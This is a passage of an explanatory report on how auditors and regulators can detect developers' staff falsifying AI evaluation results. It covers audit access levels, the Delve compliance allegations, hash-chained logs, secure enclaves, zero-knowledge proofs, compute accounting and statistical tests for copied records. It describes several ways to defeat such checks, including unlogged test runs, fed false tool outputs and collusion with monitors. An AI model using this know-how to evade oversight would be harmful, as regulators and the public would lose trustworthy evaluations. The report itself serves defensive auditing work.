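| 3, high | The full workings of every model; any process, decision or relevant member of staff | Monitoring over several years; reviewing major decisions as they happen | Several million dollars a year | Most concealment; major training runs that the developer has not disclosed | Collusion among several parties; compromised monitoring or hardware |
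| 4, very high | The same, plus inspections of buildings and hardware | Several separate teams; unannounced inspections; deliberate attempts to defeat the checks | Several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways of evading the checks |

They stress that the cost estimates are very uncertain. They recommend level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

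At level 1, the imaginary developer's auditor could give the model her own hacking tasks. If it did much better than she would expect from the reported 19 out of 40, she would have reason to doubt the report. But she would still be taking the developer's account of its own test largely on trust, and she wouldn't normally see the four altered grades.

A level 2 auditor would repeat some of the 40 tasks and read a sample of the logs. She would have a decent chance of noticing that the team had run the test twice and reported only the lower score. She would still assume that her sample was representative and that the developer was not actively deceiving her. If the developer's staff learned in advance which tasks she planned to repeat, they could make sure the records for those tasks were accurate.

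At level 3, an auditor could open every file, question all the relevant staff and read their messages about safety. Someone other than the developer would have to pay her, and an oversight body would receive the unredacted reports and could inspect the audit. Such an audit would probably catch a couple of engineers who had changed some grades. But it depends on the monitoring working as intended and on at least one auditor being honest and competent, so it could miss a scheme in which the developer's staff colluded with the people responsible for the monitoring.

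Someone investigating collusion should read an audit report's assumptions before its conclusion. A clean level 3 report is strong evidence against a cover-up by a few employees but much weaker evidence against one that included the auditors. Brundage and colleagues say that a very skeptical party would not rely on this level when the stakes are very high.

Level 4 is meant to remove the need to trust any one auditor. Several independently selected teams would check the developer, with no shared dependencies (anything whose failure could mislead more than one team). For example, if three teams all read the logs through a tool the developer runs, an engineer who tampers with the tool can deceive all three. A common funder could also pressure them all. The teams would inspect sites and interview staff with little or no notice, which leaves colluders less time to agree on a story. Brundage and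 colleagues call level 4 infeasible today and level 3 at least very difficult.

Developers have a serious objection to the higher levels. Every auditor with deep access is another person who could leak trade secrets or help someone steal a model. Brundage and colleagues suggest secure environments where auditors can run tests but can't take anything away. These environments should also prevent the developer from watching the tests, because a developer that learned the questions could prepare its models for the next audit. The software group OpenMined has tried such a setup with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

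The independence requirements for auditors grow stricter with each level, starting with a declaration of conflicts of interest. Level 2 adds waiting periods before people can move between developer and auditor, and limits how much an auditor may depend on one client. The requirement that someone other than the developer pay the auditor starts only at level 3, which seems later than necessary. A central fund for auditors' fees doesn't need new technology, as hardware inspection does, and Gujarat managed one with far less money. Even an auditor with only level 1 access would be more trustworthy if the developer couldn't choose her or stop paying her.

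### The allegations against Delve

Delve, an American startup, sold software and services that helped companies pass security audits. Companies used its main product to get a SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm gives its opinion on how well a company protects data. Businesses ask for these reports before trusting a supplier with sensitive information. The allegations concern these reports, not evaluations of AI models, though some of Delve's clients were AI companies.

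The affair began in late December 2025, when an anonymous email told hundreds of Delve's clients that the company had left a spreadsheet of confidential draft reports open to the public. The email also claimed that Delve was writing its auditors' reports for them. Some recipients compared their experiences and, in March 2026, published a long accusation under the name DeepDelver. Much of the press coverage, including that in the trade publication Corporate Compliance Insights, repeats the accusation's claim that 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports were nearly identical.

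The evidence for that figure is narrower. DeepDelver (2026), in *Delve*, searched the 494 reports for a particular sentence about security software and found it in 493. Reports from one provider can share one or many sentences for innocent reasons. Companies often start from the same template when they describe their security measures, and auditors also use standard wording.

Other details are harder to explain. The leaked reports included 259 of the type in which the auditor tests whether security measures worked over a period of months. IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) reports the allegation that all 259 contained identical auditor conclusions, including a sentence with a missing word. DeepDelver adds that all of them stated that the client had lost no customers and made no significant changes to key personnel during the period. Each also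 listed cyber insurance as a security measure, followed by a conclusion about something else.

DeepDelver's most serious allegation is that some drafts already contained the auditor's tests, the results and a favorable verdict before the client had described its company or supplied a diagram of its systems. An auditor can prepare a list of tests in advance, but she cannot honestly know the results before she sees the evidence. However, these were drafts, and the verdicts and results might have been standard text for the auditor to revise. By DeepDelver's account, Delve told one client that the draft was only a starting point. DeepDelver replies that the finished reports it compared had the same text as the drafts. This is a good response to the objection for those companies, but it doesn't settle the matter for the hundreds of others.

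DeepDelver also questions whether the auditors were independent of Delve and of each other. It alleges that more than 99 per cent of Delve's clients over six months used one of two firms, Accorp or Gradient, and that both belonged to the same operation. It cites Gradient's forms in a spreadsheet named after Accorp's audits, and a Gradient director's offer to arrange audits by both firms for less than $2,000 in total. One draft had a third firm's name on its cover and Accorp's licence number inside. These details suggest a close connection, or at least careless copying, but they don't prove that the auditors knowingly approved false reports.

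If the allegations are true, Delve's arrangement was worse than Gujarat's in one respect, because Delve could offer an audit firm hundreds of clients and take them all away, while a polluting plant could offer its auditor only its own business. Prices were low in both cases. Gujarat's auditors charged less than the cost of taking the readings, and anyone buying a security audit should ask whether the fee could pay for the work described in the report.

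In DeepDelver's account, the writer's own company adopted policies it knew were inaccurate because it didn't have time to rewrite them. It also kept quiet when Delve's software gave a prospective customer false answers about its security. So a client could help pass on a false record while believing itself to be the victim. These admissions make the account more credible in some ways because they embarrass its writers, but the writers also have an obvious interest in blaming Delve.

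### Delve's response

Delve denies the allegations. After the December email, its chief executive, Karun Kaushik, told clients that the claims were false and their reports were valid. Hindustan Times' *Indian-origin founder breaks silence on allegations against startup Delve* describes a fuller response in April 2026, in which Kaushik said the evidence pointed to an attacker who had bought Delve's service under false pretences, taken internal data and used it in a smear campaign. The company accused DeepDelver of fabricating claims and choosing screenshots selectively, and said that all compliance platforms use policy templates.

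That last point is a reasonable reply to the argument about shared wording, but it doesn't address the auditors' conclusions, which are a different part of the report. Kaushik also admitted that Delve "grew too fast and fell short of our own standard", and offered customers free repeat audits and a new network of auditors. The offer isn't an admission of fraud, since poor work could also explain it. Y Combinator, a startup investor that had backed Delve, parted ways with it.

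More material may have come from inside the company. DevelopmentCorporate's *The Delve Whistleblower Files* (2026) reports that a Delve employee gave DeepDelver internal screenshots and videos on 28 March. WeMoral's *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker* reports that no insider has come forward by name, so outsiders cannot easily judge what the source was in a position to know. It also reports that a class action followed the allegations, but neither account reports that a court or agency has found Delve liable.

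Each client had seen only its own report, which looked normal by itself. The suspicious repetitions became visible when someone could read hundreds of reports together. Whatever a court eventually decides about the affair, a regulator that wants to catch auditors who copy their conclusions should collect all of an auditor's reports in one place, instead of leaving each with the company that paid for it.

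### Taking the choice away from the developer

The simplest change is to stop developers from choosing their own auditors. Suppose five firms are qualified to audit AI developers and two of them will accept almost any explanation. A developer that knows which firms are lenient can always hire one. If a regulator assigns a firm at random, the developer gets a lenient one 40 per cent of the time. If the regulator assigns two firms at random and both must approve the record, the chance that both are lenient is 2/5 × 1/4, or 10 per cent.

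Random assignment works less well when few firms are available. If only three firms qualify and two are lenient, the chance of drawing two lenient ones rises to a third. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, while few organisations could audit a frontier developer. A new auditor also needs time to understand a complicated company. Duflo and colleagues suggest that it may be better in such settings to assign auditors for more than a year at a time. The regulator would then have to prevent the developer from ending the assignment early, for example after seeing an unfavourable draft.

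The number of audits also affects how much checking is needed. Suppose an auditor falsifies 15 reports and a second team independently rechecks each with a probability of 20 per cent, the rate used in Gujarat. The chance that it rechecks none of them is 0.8¹⁵, or about 3.5 per cent. If the auditor had only three AI developers as clients and falsified all three reports, the second team would have to recheck each with a probability of about 67 per cent to keep her chance of escaping a recheck that low. AI audits are few and important enough that a second team should probably recheck part of every one.

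The team that does the backchecks also needs protection from conflicts of interest. In Gujarat, the colleges that did them could not take over the auditors' clients, so they had no business reason to discredit honest work. They also didn't depend on the auditors for income. If two AI evaluation companies checked each other's audits every year, each could punish the other for an unfavorable report. It would be safer to give the backchecks to a government institute or a university group that does no paid work for developers.

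A rule that requires an auditor to be "independent" might forbid her to own shares in the developer but still let the developer choose her, negotiate her fee and replace her. Gujarat already had limits on how long an auditor could serve and penalties for false reports, but nearly three in ten readings were falsely favorable. Anyone judging a law, a contract or a company's pledge should check who can appoint and dismiss the auditor, where her fee comes from, and whether anyone repeats her work.

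The leading developers' arrangements partly meet this standard. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an external review and approve the reviewers, which takes some of the choice away from the executives whose decision is under review. But the trust is part of Anthropic's own governance, and approving a reviewer is a weaker safeguard than having a regulator assign one. OpenAI's outside assessors have access to evaluation data and engineers, which should make them harder to deceive, but OpenAI can replace them just as easily. They would be in a stronger position if OpenAI had to tell a regulator whenever it ended an assessor's contract, and if the assessor were free to explain what she had found.

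<!-- Note for the editor, not for print: the researcher supplied no sources on Illinois SB 315, California SB 813 and AB 1405, the EU code of practice, the White House accord or the embedded-evaluator pledges, so the comparison of these is missing and needs new research. Delve's current legal position also needs checking against court records. -->

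## Keeping records that cannot be changed unnoticed

Even an auditor whom the developer can't choose or dismiss may read altered files, because she often arrives weeks after a test, and until then the developer's staff run the servers that store the transcripts. It is hard to stop an administrator with full access from changing a file, but much easier to make sure that somebody outside the company will notice the change.

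The basic tool is a hash, a short fingerprint that software computes from a file. Anyone who hashes the same file gets the same fingerprint, but changing a single character produces a very different one.

### Four runs in a chain

In a hash chain, the software computes each entry's hash from the entry and the previous hash. Suppose the imaginary developer runs its 40 hacking tasks four times, and the model solves 18, 23, 17 and 19. A toy rule replaces the real hash function here. It multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds the new score and keeps the last two digits, starting from a hash of 0. An engineer later changes the second score from 23 to 19, which takes it below the limit of 20.

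| Run | True score | Hash | Score after the change | Recomputed hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| 2 | 23 | 49 | 19 | 45 |
| 3 | 17 | 60 | 17 | 32 |
| 4 | 19 | 39 | 19 | 43 |

The original hash for run 2 is 49, the last two digits of 7 × 18 + 23 = 149. If the engineer changes only the score, the stored 49 no longer matches it. If he also corrects the 49 to 45, the hash for run 3 is wrong, so he has to rewrite every later hash in the log, and the last one changes from 39 to 43.

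The toy rule allows only 100 different hashes, so a forger could quickly find false scores that also end in 39. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, allows about 10⁷⁷ hashes, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash.

A Merkle tree combines hashes in pairs instead of in a line. Under the toy rule, runs 1 and 2 combine to give 49, runs 3 and 4 give 38, and those two numbers give the root, 81. Changing run 2 to 19 changes the 49 to 45 and the root to 53. An auditor who already holds the root can check run 2 using only that run, the 18 beside it and the 38 from the other pair. In a log of a million runs, she would need about 20 hashes. Since a real tree contains hashes of whole files, the developer can prove that one transcript belongs to the log without showing her the rest. A similarly short proof can show that today's log still contains all of yesterday's.

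### Why someone outside must hold the latest hash

An engineer who can write to the whole log can also recompute the chain in a fraction of a second. The new chain of 18, 45, 32 and 43 is consistent, so an auditor seeing it for the first time will find nothing wrong. Only someone who already has the 39 from the original chain can tell that the log has changed.

The developer therefore has to send the latest hash to someone outside any group that might collude. The recipient learns nothing about the tests from it, so a regulator, a university or even a competitor could keep it. If several independent recipients each keep a copy, the colluders need all of them to lie. The auditor must get the hash directly from the recipients, since a developer that has rewritten its log can also supply a matching hash.

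If the company lodges a hash every Friday, staff who see an unwelcome score on Monday have four days to change it. Software that lodges the hash as soon as a run ends gives them almost no time to agree on a change.

The web already uses a system like this to expose false certificates. A browser accepts a bank's site as real because a company called a certificate authority has signed a certificate for the site's name. In 2011 an intruder at DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, issued false certificates, including one for Google's sites that someone used to spy on people in Iran. Engineers at Google then developed Certificate Transparency, in which certificates go into public append-only logs built as Merkle trees. Chrome and Safari reject a certificate that lacks signed receipts from such logs. Anyone can read the logs, so a site's owner can watch for certificates in the site's name that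 the owner never requested.

A dishonest log operator could still show one version of the log to browsers and another to the people watching it. Outside witnesses can prevent this by signing each new root only after checking that it extends the last one they signed. The operator then can't maintain two versions without the witnesses' help.

Certificate Transparency works largely because browsers reject unlogged certificates. A log of AI evaluations would need similar enforcement, such as a regulator that disregards any score without a receipt from the log. False entries would also be harder for outsiders to recognise. A website's owner can spot a false certificate because it knows which ones it requested, but nobody outside an AI developer knows which tests its staff ran.

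Incident records can use the same system. Monitoring software can number each alert and submit its hash when the alert fires. An engineer who later deletes alert 212 leaves a gap between 211 and 213, even if no one else had read it.

### Registering a run before it starts

The team can also register a hash of its plan before the first task, so it can't change the method later unnoticed. This is called a commitment, because the team can keep the plan secret for now but can't later produce a different plan that matches the hash.

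| What to commit to | What the team could otherwise do unnoticed |
|---|---|
| Task set | Replace tasks that the model solved |
| Model weights | Test a weaker model and report the score under the released model's name |
| Harness version | Remove a tool the model was using well |
| Settings, such as attempts per task | Allow fewer attempts after a high score |
| Number of runs | Keep going until a convenient score turns up |
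| Scoring rule, including what happens after a crash | Redefine a pass, or exclude tasks because of their results |

If the plan contains something short, such as "three runs", an outsider could guess it by hashing the likely answers. Adding a long random number to the text before hashing it, and revealing the number later, prevents this.

During the test, the harness should log every message between the model and its tools, every crash and restart, the first grade for each task, and any later change to a grade, with the name of whoever made it. The most important entry marks the start of a run, and an outside recipient needs to have it before the first task begins. Every started run must then appear in the log as finished, crashed or cancelled.

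An auditor can use those start entries to catch a team that drops unwanted runs, just by counting them. Suppose the model has a 57.5 per cent chance of solving each task, so that it solves 23 of 40 on average. By luck alone, it will solve 19 or fewer, and so fall below the limit, in about 13 per cent of runs. Over five runs, the chance that this happens at least once is about half. The team can publish that run and omit the other four, but the log will show five starts, so the auditor can ask for the missing results without knowing anything about hacking.

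*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites research on a real case of this kind, in which a frontier developer tested 27 private variants of its model on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, and then published the top scorer.

Honest teams start many runs they never report while fixing bugs in the harness, so an auditor may find 60 starts behind a single published score and have no reason for alarm. The team should label each of these runs as a trial before it begins, because otherwise it could call any bad run a trial afterwards.

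### Attested hardware

A log shows that nobody has changed a transcript since its hash reached an outsider, but not that the transcript came from the registered model. An engineer could write the whole transcript by hand and log it a minute later.

Some processors can provide this evidence by running a program in an enclave, a sealed area whose memory the chip encrypts so that even the machine's owner can't read it. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip, and the chip uses it to sign a hash of the software running in the enclave. This signed statement is called an attestation. Before sending any files, an outsider checks that the manufacturer's signature is valid, that the attestation is fresh, and that the hash matches the software she agreed to. If the software is open source and always compiles to the same file, she can compute the expected hash herself.

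According to Trask and colleagues, a cloud company would have to collude with the chip's manufacturer to break a secure enclave's guarantees. This makes it much harder for a few engineers at a developer to falsify a run, which they could otherwise do without outside help. However, outsiders must trust the manufacturer, whose lowest layer of software they cannot inspect. Researchers have also repeatedly found flaws in earlier enclaves.

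Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, describe OpenMined's 2024 pilot with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, which used an enclave on an Nvidia H100 processor. GPT-2, an old public model, stood in for Anthropic's own models, and five rows of a public biology dataset stood in for the institute's secret tests. Both sides practised on mock files, reviewed the code and had to approve it before the enclave would run it. The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on a call, including 1 minute and 11 seconds to transfer the files and run the test. The pilot showed that two organisations could agree on a joint computation.

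*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) adds a public log. The developer uploads an encrypted model to the enclave, and the auditor uploads encrypted test code and data. The enclave runs the test and signs a statement linking the result to the hashes of the model, code and data. This statement is then added to the log. A customer can later check that the model answering her questions has the same hash as the audited one, which would expose a developer that had one model audited and sold another.

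Schnabl and colleagues tested the design on Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, using 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. Amazon's enclaves could not use a graphics processor, so 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) cost $5.80, 48 times the $0.12 they cost on an ordinary graphics processor. The enclave itself only about doubled the cost, and the slow processor accounts for the rest. The researchers expect an overhead of perhaps five times on graphics processors that support enclaves.

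They also had to compress the model to fit it in memory. The compressed version scored 51.4 per cent on a test of general knowledge, compared with 58.9 per cent for the original, and compression caused part of the difference. An enclave can certify that the compressed copy came from the original, but not that the two behave alike. A developer could benefit from having the weaker copy audited in a test of dangerous abilities.

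### A secret model meets a secret test

In August 2026, Isaac, Messing and Lum announced in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that Google DeepMind had let outsiders test one of its smaller closed models, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, in an enclave. The testers were AVERI, a research institute for AI auditing, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute. AVERI used prompts that no model had processed before. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* adds that Google DeepMind could see neither the testers' prompts nor the model's responses. Staff who can't read the responses don't know which ones they would need to change to falsify the results.

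In their technical report, Trask and colleagues give an overhead of less than 5 per cent, but they take this figure from an earlier Nvidia publication, not from measurements in the pilot. They publish no scores. They see legal agreements and code review, more than computing overhead, as the main obstacles.

The pilot also relied on Google more than the general description of enclaves suggests. Replacing Google's proprietary code with open code would have taken too much engineering, so AVERI accepted that outsiders couldn't inspect all of it. They also couldn't rebuild the exact operating system, and Google's own services signed and verified the attestation. Google owned the model, ran the cloud and took part in checking that nobody had tampered with the test. Trask and colleagues acknowledge this and plan to fix it. The weakness matters little for a pilot meant to keep prompts secret, and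 nothing suggests that anyone abused it. An auditor who suspected the developer would want another company to host the enclave and someone else to verify it.

Whoever launches the enclave can also switch it off, so a developer acting as host could stop a run that was going badly and start again. The second run's attestation would be valid, but an outside record of every start would reveal the first run. More trials may follow. NIST, the US standards agency, describes an agreement under which CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, will research confidential evaluations with OpenMined.

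### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a calculation produced a stated result without revealing its secret inputs. For an evaluation, the developer publishes a hash of the model's weights and then proves that a model with that hash gave the reported answers to the evaluation questions. Anyone can check the proof, even years later, without seeing the weights or trusting a chip manufacturer.

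South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, showed that this could work for many kinds of model, using a type of proof that is short and quick to check but extremely slow to produce. For their largest language model, which had only 250,000 parameters, each proof took 46 minutes, and every token the model generated needed its own proof. They suggested that a developer could return the model's answers first and prove them later, or prove only the answers that somebody challenged.

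The technology has improved quickly. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proves the output of a model with 32 billion parameters on a single graphics processor. It also describes FlashProve, a system from Anthropic that handles a model with 400.7 billion parameters, about 1.6 million times as many as in the 2024 experiment. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) cites FlashProve's cost.

| Work | Largest language model proved | Cost of proving | Hides the weights? |
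|---|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues | nanoGPT, 250,000 parameters | 46 minutes per token | Yes |
| Solberg | Qwen2.5-32B | 41 to 50 times the time needed to compute the same tokens without a proof; 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | No |
| FlashProve, as Solberg and Song describe it | Llama 4 Maverick, 400.7 billion parameters | 71 to 93 times the time an ordinary system needs to read the prompt | Yes |

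Money is no longer the main obstacle to producing proofs for a model of moderate size. Solberg puts the cost at 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens. If the 40 hacking tasks produced 4 million tokens, proving them at that rate would cost about $60. The actual cost would be higher, because a hacking transcript can be far longer than 4,096 tokens and the cost per token rises with length. A closed model is harder to handle because its weights must stay secret, and Solberg calculates that proofs from his system would leak them after about 20,000 uses.

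Methods that use less computation check less. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) compares a full proof that took 388 seconds for a model with 7 billion parameters with a check that opens only one path through the network and takes about 12 milliseconds to verify. Song's system checks random samples of the computation while the model runs normally. At its default settings, a provider could replace just under half the tokens in every answer and still pass. Song chose that limit to catch companies that save money by running a cheaper model. It would be far too loose for an evaluation record, where changing a few words can turn a pass into a failure. Stricter settings require more computation.

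Even a full proof may be about a slightly different model from the one customers use. Solberg has to convert the model's arithmetic to whole numbers, and the converted model's most likely next token differs from the original's at about 14 per cent of positions in a standard text. A developer would have to run the converted version for its customers or show that the difference doesn't affect the score.

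Hacking tests pose another difficulty, because the model sends commands to a target computer and acts on the output it receives. The proof shows that the model responded correctly to that output, but not that the output came from the target. An engineer could feed the model false error messages until it gave up, then produce a valid proof of the failed attempt. Song explicitly excludes the truth of tool outputs from the guarantee. For such a test, the target and the harness would also need to run in an enclave.

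### False entries and missing runs

These methods preserve a false entry as faithfully as a true one. Suppose the run operator registers a harness with a broken network tool, and the task author, who is in on the scheme, confirms the settings. The model solves 12 tasks. The log is intact, the attestation is valid, and a zero-knowledge proof would be too. An auditor will find the problem only if she examines the registered harness or reruns some tasks with her own. The log still helps her, because the colluders can't swap in a working harness when she asks to see it.

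A run outside the logged system leaves no entry. The team could test the model privately, see it solve 23 tasks, work out which settings would lower the score, and then register its plan. The log would show a single registered run with an accurately recorded result. A proof doesn't help either, because it shows that a run took place but not that it was the only one.

Compute accounting is meant to find these missing runs. An auditor adds up the processor time that the logged runs should have taken and compares it with the time the processors were busy. Brundage and colleagues say auditors should see confidential information, including how computing power is allocated.

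This method could miss small tests, as an example with invented figures shows. A developer with 10,000 processors has 1.68 million processor-hours available in a week. The hacking test needs 8 processors for 12 hours, or 96 processor-hours. If the logs account for 99 per cent of the available hours, the remaining 1 per cent could hide 175 such tests. The same method would easily reveal a secret training run that occupied a tenth of the processors.

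Accounting for a smaller group of machines works better. If the developer allowed unreleased models to run on only 16 processors, a 1 per cent discrepancy would come to 27 processor-hours a week, and a hidden test that used 96 would stand out. The developer could enforce the restriction by encrypting the weights and having an outside party log each release of the key. But in practice many employees use a new model for ordinary work before its release. A team could give it the hacking tasks through the same internal service, and the processor records would look like those of a busy afternoon of ordinary work.

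The records also need an independent source. If the developer rents its processors, the cloud company's bills provide one. But if it owns its data centres, its own staff usually keep the records, and the auditor must rely on the people she is checking. Attested hardware could eventually sign its own record of use, but the Gemini pilot covered sessions on a machine with one graphics processor, and Trask and colleagues leave clusters to future work. For now, compute accounting is a reasonable way to look for a large undisclosed training run, but it works poorly for an undisclosed run of 40 tasks.

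<!-- Note for the editor, not for print: the researcher supplied no sources on hash chains, Merkle trees, Certificate Transparency (including DigiNotar and browser rules), registration of runs or compute accounting. Those parts rest on general knowledge and reasoning and need checking against sources. FlashProve is described second-hand from Solberg and Song. -->

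## Testing whether separate records agree too closely

A log can prove that nobody changed an entry later, but people who agree on a lie in advance can enter it from the start. Their records then have to match, and the easiest way to make them match is to copy. An investigator can therefore measure whether two supposedly independent records agree more closely than honest ones would.

Agreement on correct answers is weak evidence of collusion, because two competent graders who read the same transcript ought to give it the same grade. Shared errors are stronger evidence, because honest people working separately can make many different mistakes and seldom make the same one. Identical odd phrases and long repeated strings of numbers are also stronger evidence than matching correct answers.

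### Twelve shared errors

Suppose two graders each label the same 500 transcripts as dangerous or harmless. An expert panel later finds that each grader mislabeled 20 transcripts, 12 of them the same. If the graders erred independently and every transcript was equally hard, they would share 20 × 20 / 500 = 0.8 errors on average. The chance of them sharing 12 or more would be less than one in a trillion.

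The graders gave the same label to 96.8 per cent of the transcripts, compared with about 92.3 per cent for independent graders of the same accuracy. This overall agreement would not have attracted attention, because a manager might have thought they were good at the job.

But some transcripts are harder to grade than others. In most of them the model plainly refuses or plainly complies, and graders tend to make their errors on the rest. Suppose all the errors fall in the same 50 hard transcripts, and each grader has an independent 40 per cent chance of getting each one wrong. The two graders would then share 50 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 8 errors on average, and they would share 12 or more about 9 per cent of the time. That calculation lets each grader's total number of errors vary. If both totals are fixed at the 20 that the panel found, the chance of 12 or more shared errors is about 2 per cent.

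Even among the hard transcripts, some will be harder than others. If each grader gets ten of them wrong 80 per cent of the time and the other 40 wrong 30 per cent of the time, each still averages 20 errors, but the average number they share rises to 10. Twelve shared errors would then be unremarkable. A company with ten graders also has 45 pairs to compare, and one pair will look the most suspicious even if nobody colluded.

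An investigator first models how much agreement honest work would produce, given the difficulty of each item and the skill of each person. Only agreement beyond that needs explaining, and she considers innocent causes before collusion. If she used the two suspects' own errors to decide which transcripts were hard, she could explain away any amount of copying. Other graders' errors, or disagreements within a fresh panel, are a fairer measure of difficulty.

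The number of possible labels also matters. When the only choices are "dangerous" and "harmless", two graders who both mislabel a transcript must give the same wrong label. If they had ten kinds of misbehaviour to choose from, choosing the same wrong one would be stronger evidence of collusion.

### Tests from the study of exam copying

Psychologists and statisticians developed tests for this problem to catch students who copy from each other. James Wollack's omega, published in 1997, starts with one student suspected of copying and another suspected of being the source. For each question *i*, the investigator estimates *pᵢ*, the chance that the suspect would have given the source's answer, right or wrong, without copying. If *M* is the number of answers that actually match, then

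ω = (M − Σpᵢ) / √(Σpᵢ(1 − pᵢ)).

Omega is the number of matches beyond what honest work would produce on average, divided by the standard deviation of that number. An omega of 3 means the excess is three standard deviations.

The allowance for difficulty is in the *pᵢ*. Wollack takes them from a model in which the chance of choosing option *k* depends on the student's ability, θ:

P(k) = exp(aₖ + bₖθ) / Σⱼ exp(aⱼ + bⱼθ).

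The values of *a* and *b* come from the answers of many other students and describe how attractive each option is at each level of ability. When two weak students choose the same wrong option, the match adds little to omega if most weak students choose it, and a lot if hardly anyone does.

The generalised binomial test, which Wim van der Linden and Leonardo Sotaridona published in 2006, treats the two people alike and doesn't need to name a source. The chance of a match on question *i* is now the chance that both choose the same option, added up over all the options:

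mᵢ = Σₖ P(A chooses k) × P(B chooses k).

The test then builds up the exact probability of every possible number of matches, one question at a time. If fᵢ(x) is the chance of exactly *x* matches in the first *i* questions, then

fᵢ(x) = mᵢ fᵢ₋₁(x − 1) + (1 − mᵢ) fᵢ₋₁(x),

starting from a certainty of no matches before the first question. The two terms are the two ways of reaching *x*: a match on this question, or no match on it.

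The exact calculation can matter when there are few items. Suppose two graders label four transcripts, with chances of an honest match of 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1, and match on all four. Omega is (4 − 2) / √0.5, or 2.83, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.2 per cent under the normal distribution. The exact probability of four matches is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.1, or 1.4 per cent, about six times as high. The two methods usually give closer results with hundreds of items, but many AI evaluations have only a few dozen.

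To use either test on AI graders, an investigator needs enough honest labels of the same transcripts to estimate the probabilities. Getting them may be the hardest part, because a developer might have only three graders, and if all three collude, their shared errors will look like ordinary mistakes on difficult work. Tests of this kind also have limited power. Jacob and Levitt (2003) remark in *Rotten Apples* that methods for detecting copying between students mostly catch only the most egregious cases.

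### Copied text and copied rows

Matching hashes show that two files are identical, but the hashes will no longer match if someone changes even the date in one file. To find near-duplicates, software can list every distinct run of, say, five consecutive words in each text, then divide the number of runs the texts share by the number that appear in either. If one incident report has 180 distinct runs, another has 170 and they share 140, the similarity is 140 / 210, or 67 per cent.

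The investigator should remove the company's template before treating that similarity as a sign of copying. If the template supplies 130 of the shared runs, removing it leaves 50 runs in one report and 40 in the other, with 10 in common. The similarity then falls to 10 / 80, or 12.5 per cent. She should next read the 10 shared runs. An unusual misspelling, or a missing word like the one Delve's reports allegedly shared, deserves more attention than a phrase like "the on-call engineer was notified".

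Numerical records need a similar allowance for chance matches. If any two honest readings have a 10 per cent chance of being equal, a given run of five readings on one sheet will match a given run on another with a probability of 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. But two sheets of 600 readings each have about 355,000 pairs of places where such runs could start, so honest sheets will share three or four matching runs on average. Even a search through every pair among several hundred honest sheets would almost never find a matching run of 20 readings, unless the readings drift in a regular way that makes neighbouring values alike.

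The search has to allow for rows copied to a different position. If someone pastes rows 1 to 100 of an old sheet into rows 201 to 300 of a new one, comparing each row with the row of the same number will miss the copy. In AI evaluations, the values to compare include response times, token counts and the numbers in model-written experiment reports. Hundreds of response times recorded to the millisecond should hardly ever recur in the same order.

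### Teachers who changed their pupils' answers

Jacob and Levitt wanted to know how often teachers or administrators in Chicago's public schools cheated on pupils' tests, for example by altering answer sheets before the school sent them in. They studied multiple-choice tests in reading and mathematics taken between 1993 and 2000. Their data included every pupil's answer to every question and covered more than 700,000 yearly pupil results in over 40,000 classes.

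They used two indicators. One measures whether a class's scores jumped and then failed to hold up. They ranked each class's average gain against all others in the same subject, grade and year, on a scale from 0 to 1, and calculated

SCORE = (rank of this year's gain)² + (1 − rank of the same pupils' gain next year)².

A class that goes from 0.95 this year to 0.05 the next scores 1.81. A class that had a good teacher might go from 0.95 to 0.60, which gives 1.06.

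The other indicator, ANSWERS, concerns the agreement between pupils. Jacob and Levitt ranked each class on four measures and added the squares of the ranks:

- how improbable its most improbable block of identical answers to consecutive questions was;
- how strongly the pupils' answers agreed across the whole test;
- how much that agreement varied from question to question, since a teacher who alters a few questions leaves the others alone;
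- how far pupils missed easy questions and got hard ones right, compared with others who had the same total score.

For the block measure, they used each pupil's earlier and later scores and background to estimate the chance that the pupil would give each answer. They then multiplied the probabilities for everyone in the block. To use invented figures, if ten bright pupils each have a 95 per cent chance of getting each of the first five questions right, there is about an 8 per cent chance that all ten will get all five right. If fifteen weak pupils each have a 30 per cent chance of getting each of the last five right, the chance that they all will is about 10⁻³⁹.

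Nobody should take such a number literally, because its calculation treats the answers of pupils in a class as independent. Jacob and Levitt acknowledge that this is unlikely, since classmates share a teacher. They avoided most of the problem by ranking classes against one another instead of relying on the probabilities.

Either indicator can be high by chance. Among ordinary classes, those with somewhat odd answer strings are only slightly more likely than others to show a jump followed by a fall. Among the classes with the most suspicious strings, the proportion showing this pattern rises steeply. Jacob and Levitt extended the mild trend from the middle of the range to the top and treated the excess above it as cheating. Depending on the cut-offs, they estimated that 1.1 to 2.1 per cent of classes cheated on any given test, and 3.4 to 5.6 per cent on at least one of the four tests in a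 year. They summarise this as at least 4 to 5 per cent of classes.

The researchers also looked for innocent causes. If a teacher spends months on fractions, her pupils will give similar answers to questions about fractions. But the most closely correlated questions in the suspect classes were no more likely to test the same skill than those in other classes. When the researchers sorted pupils at random into imaginary classes, the method found no cheating. In many real classes, nearly every pupil finished the test with a string of the same letter. The researchers excluded this pattern, partly because a teacher could say she had told pupils beforehand to fill in blanks that way.

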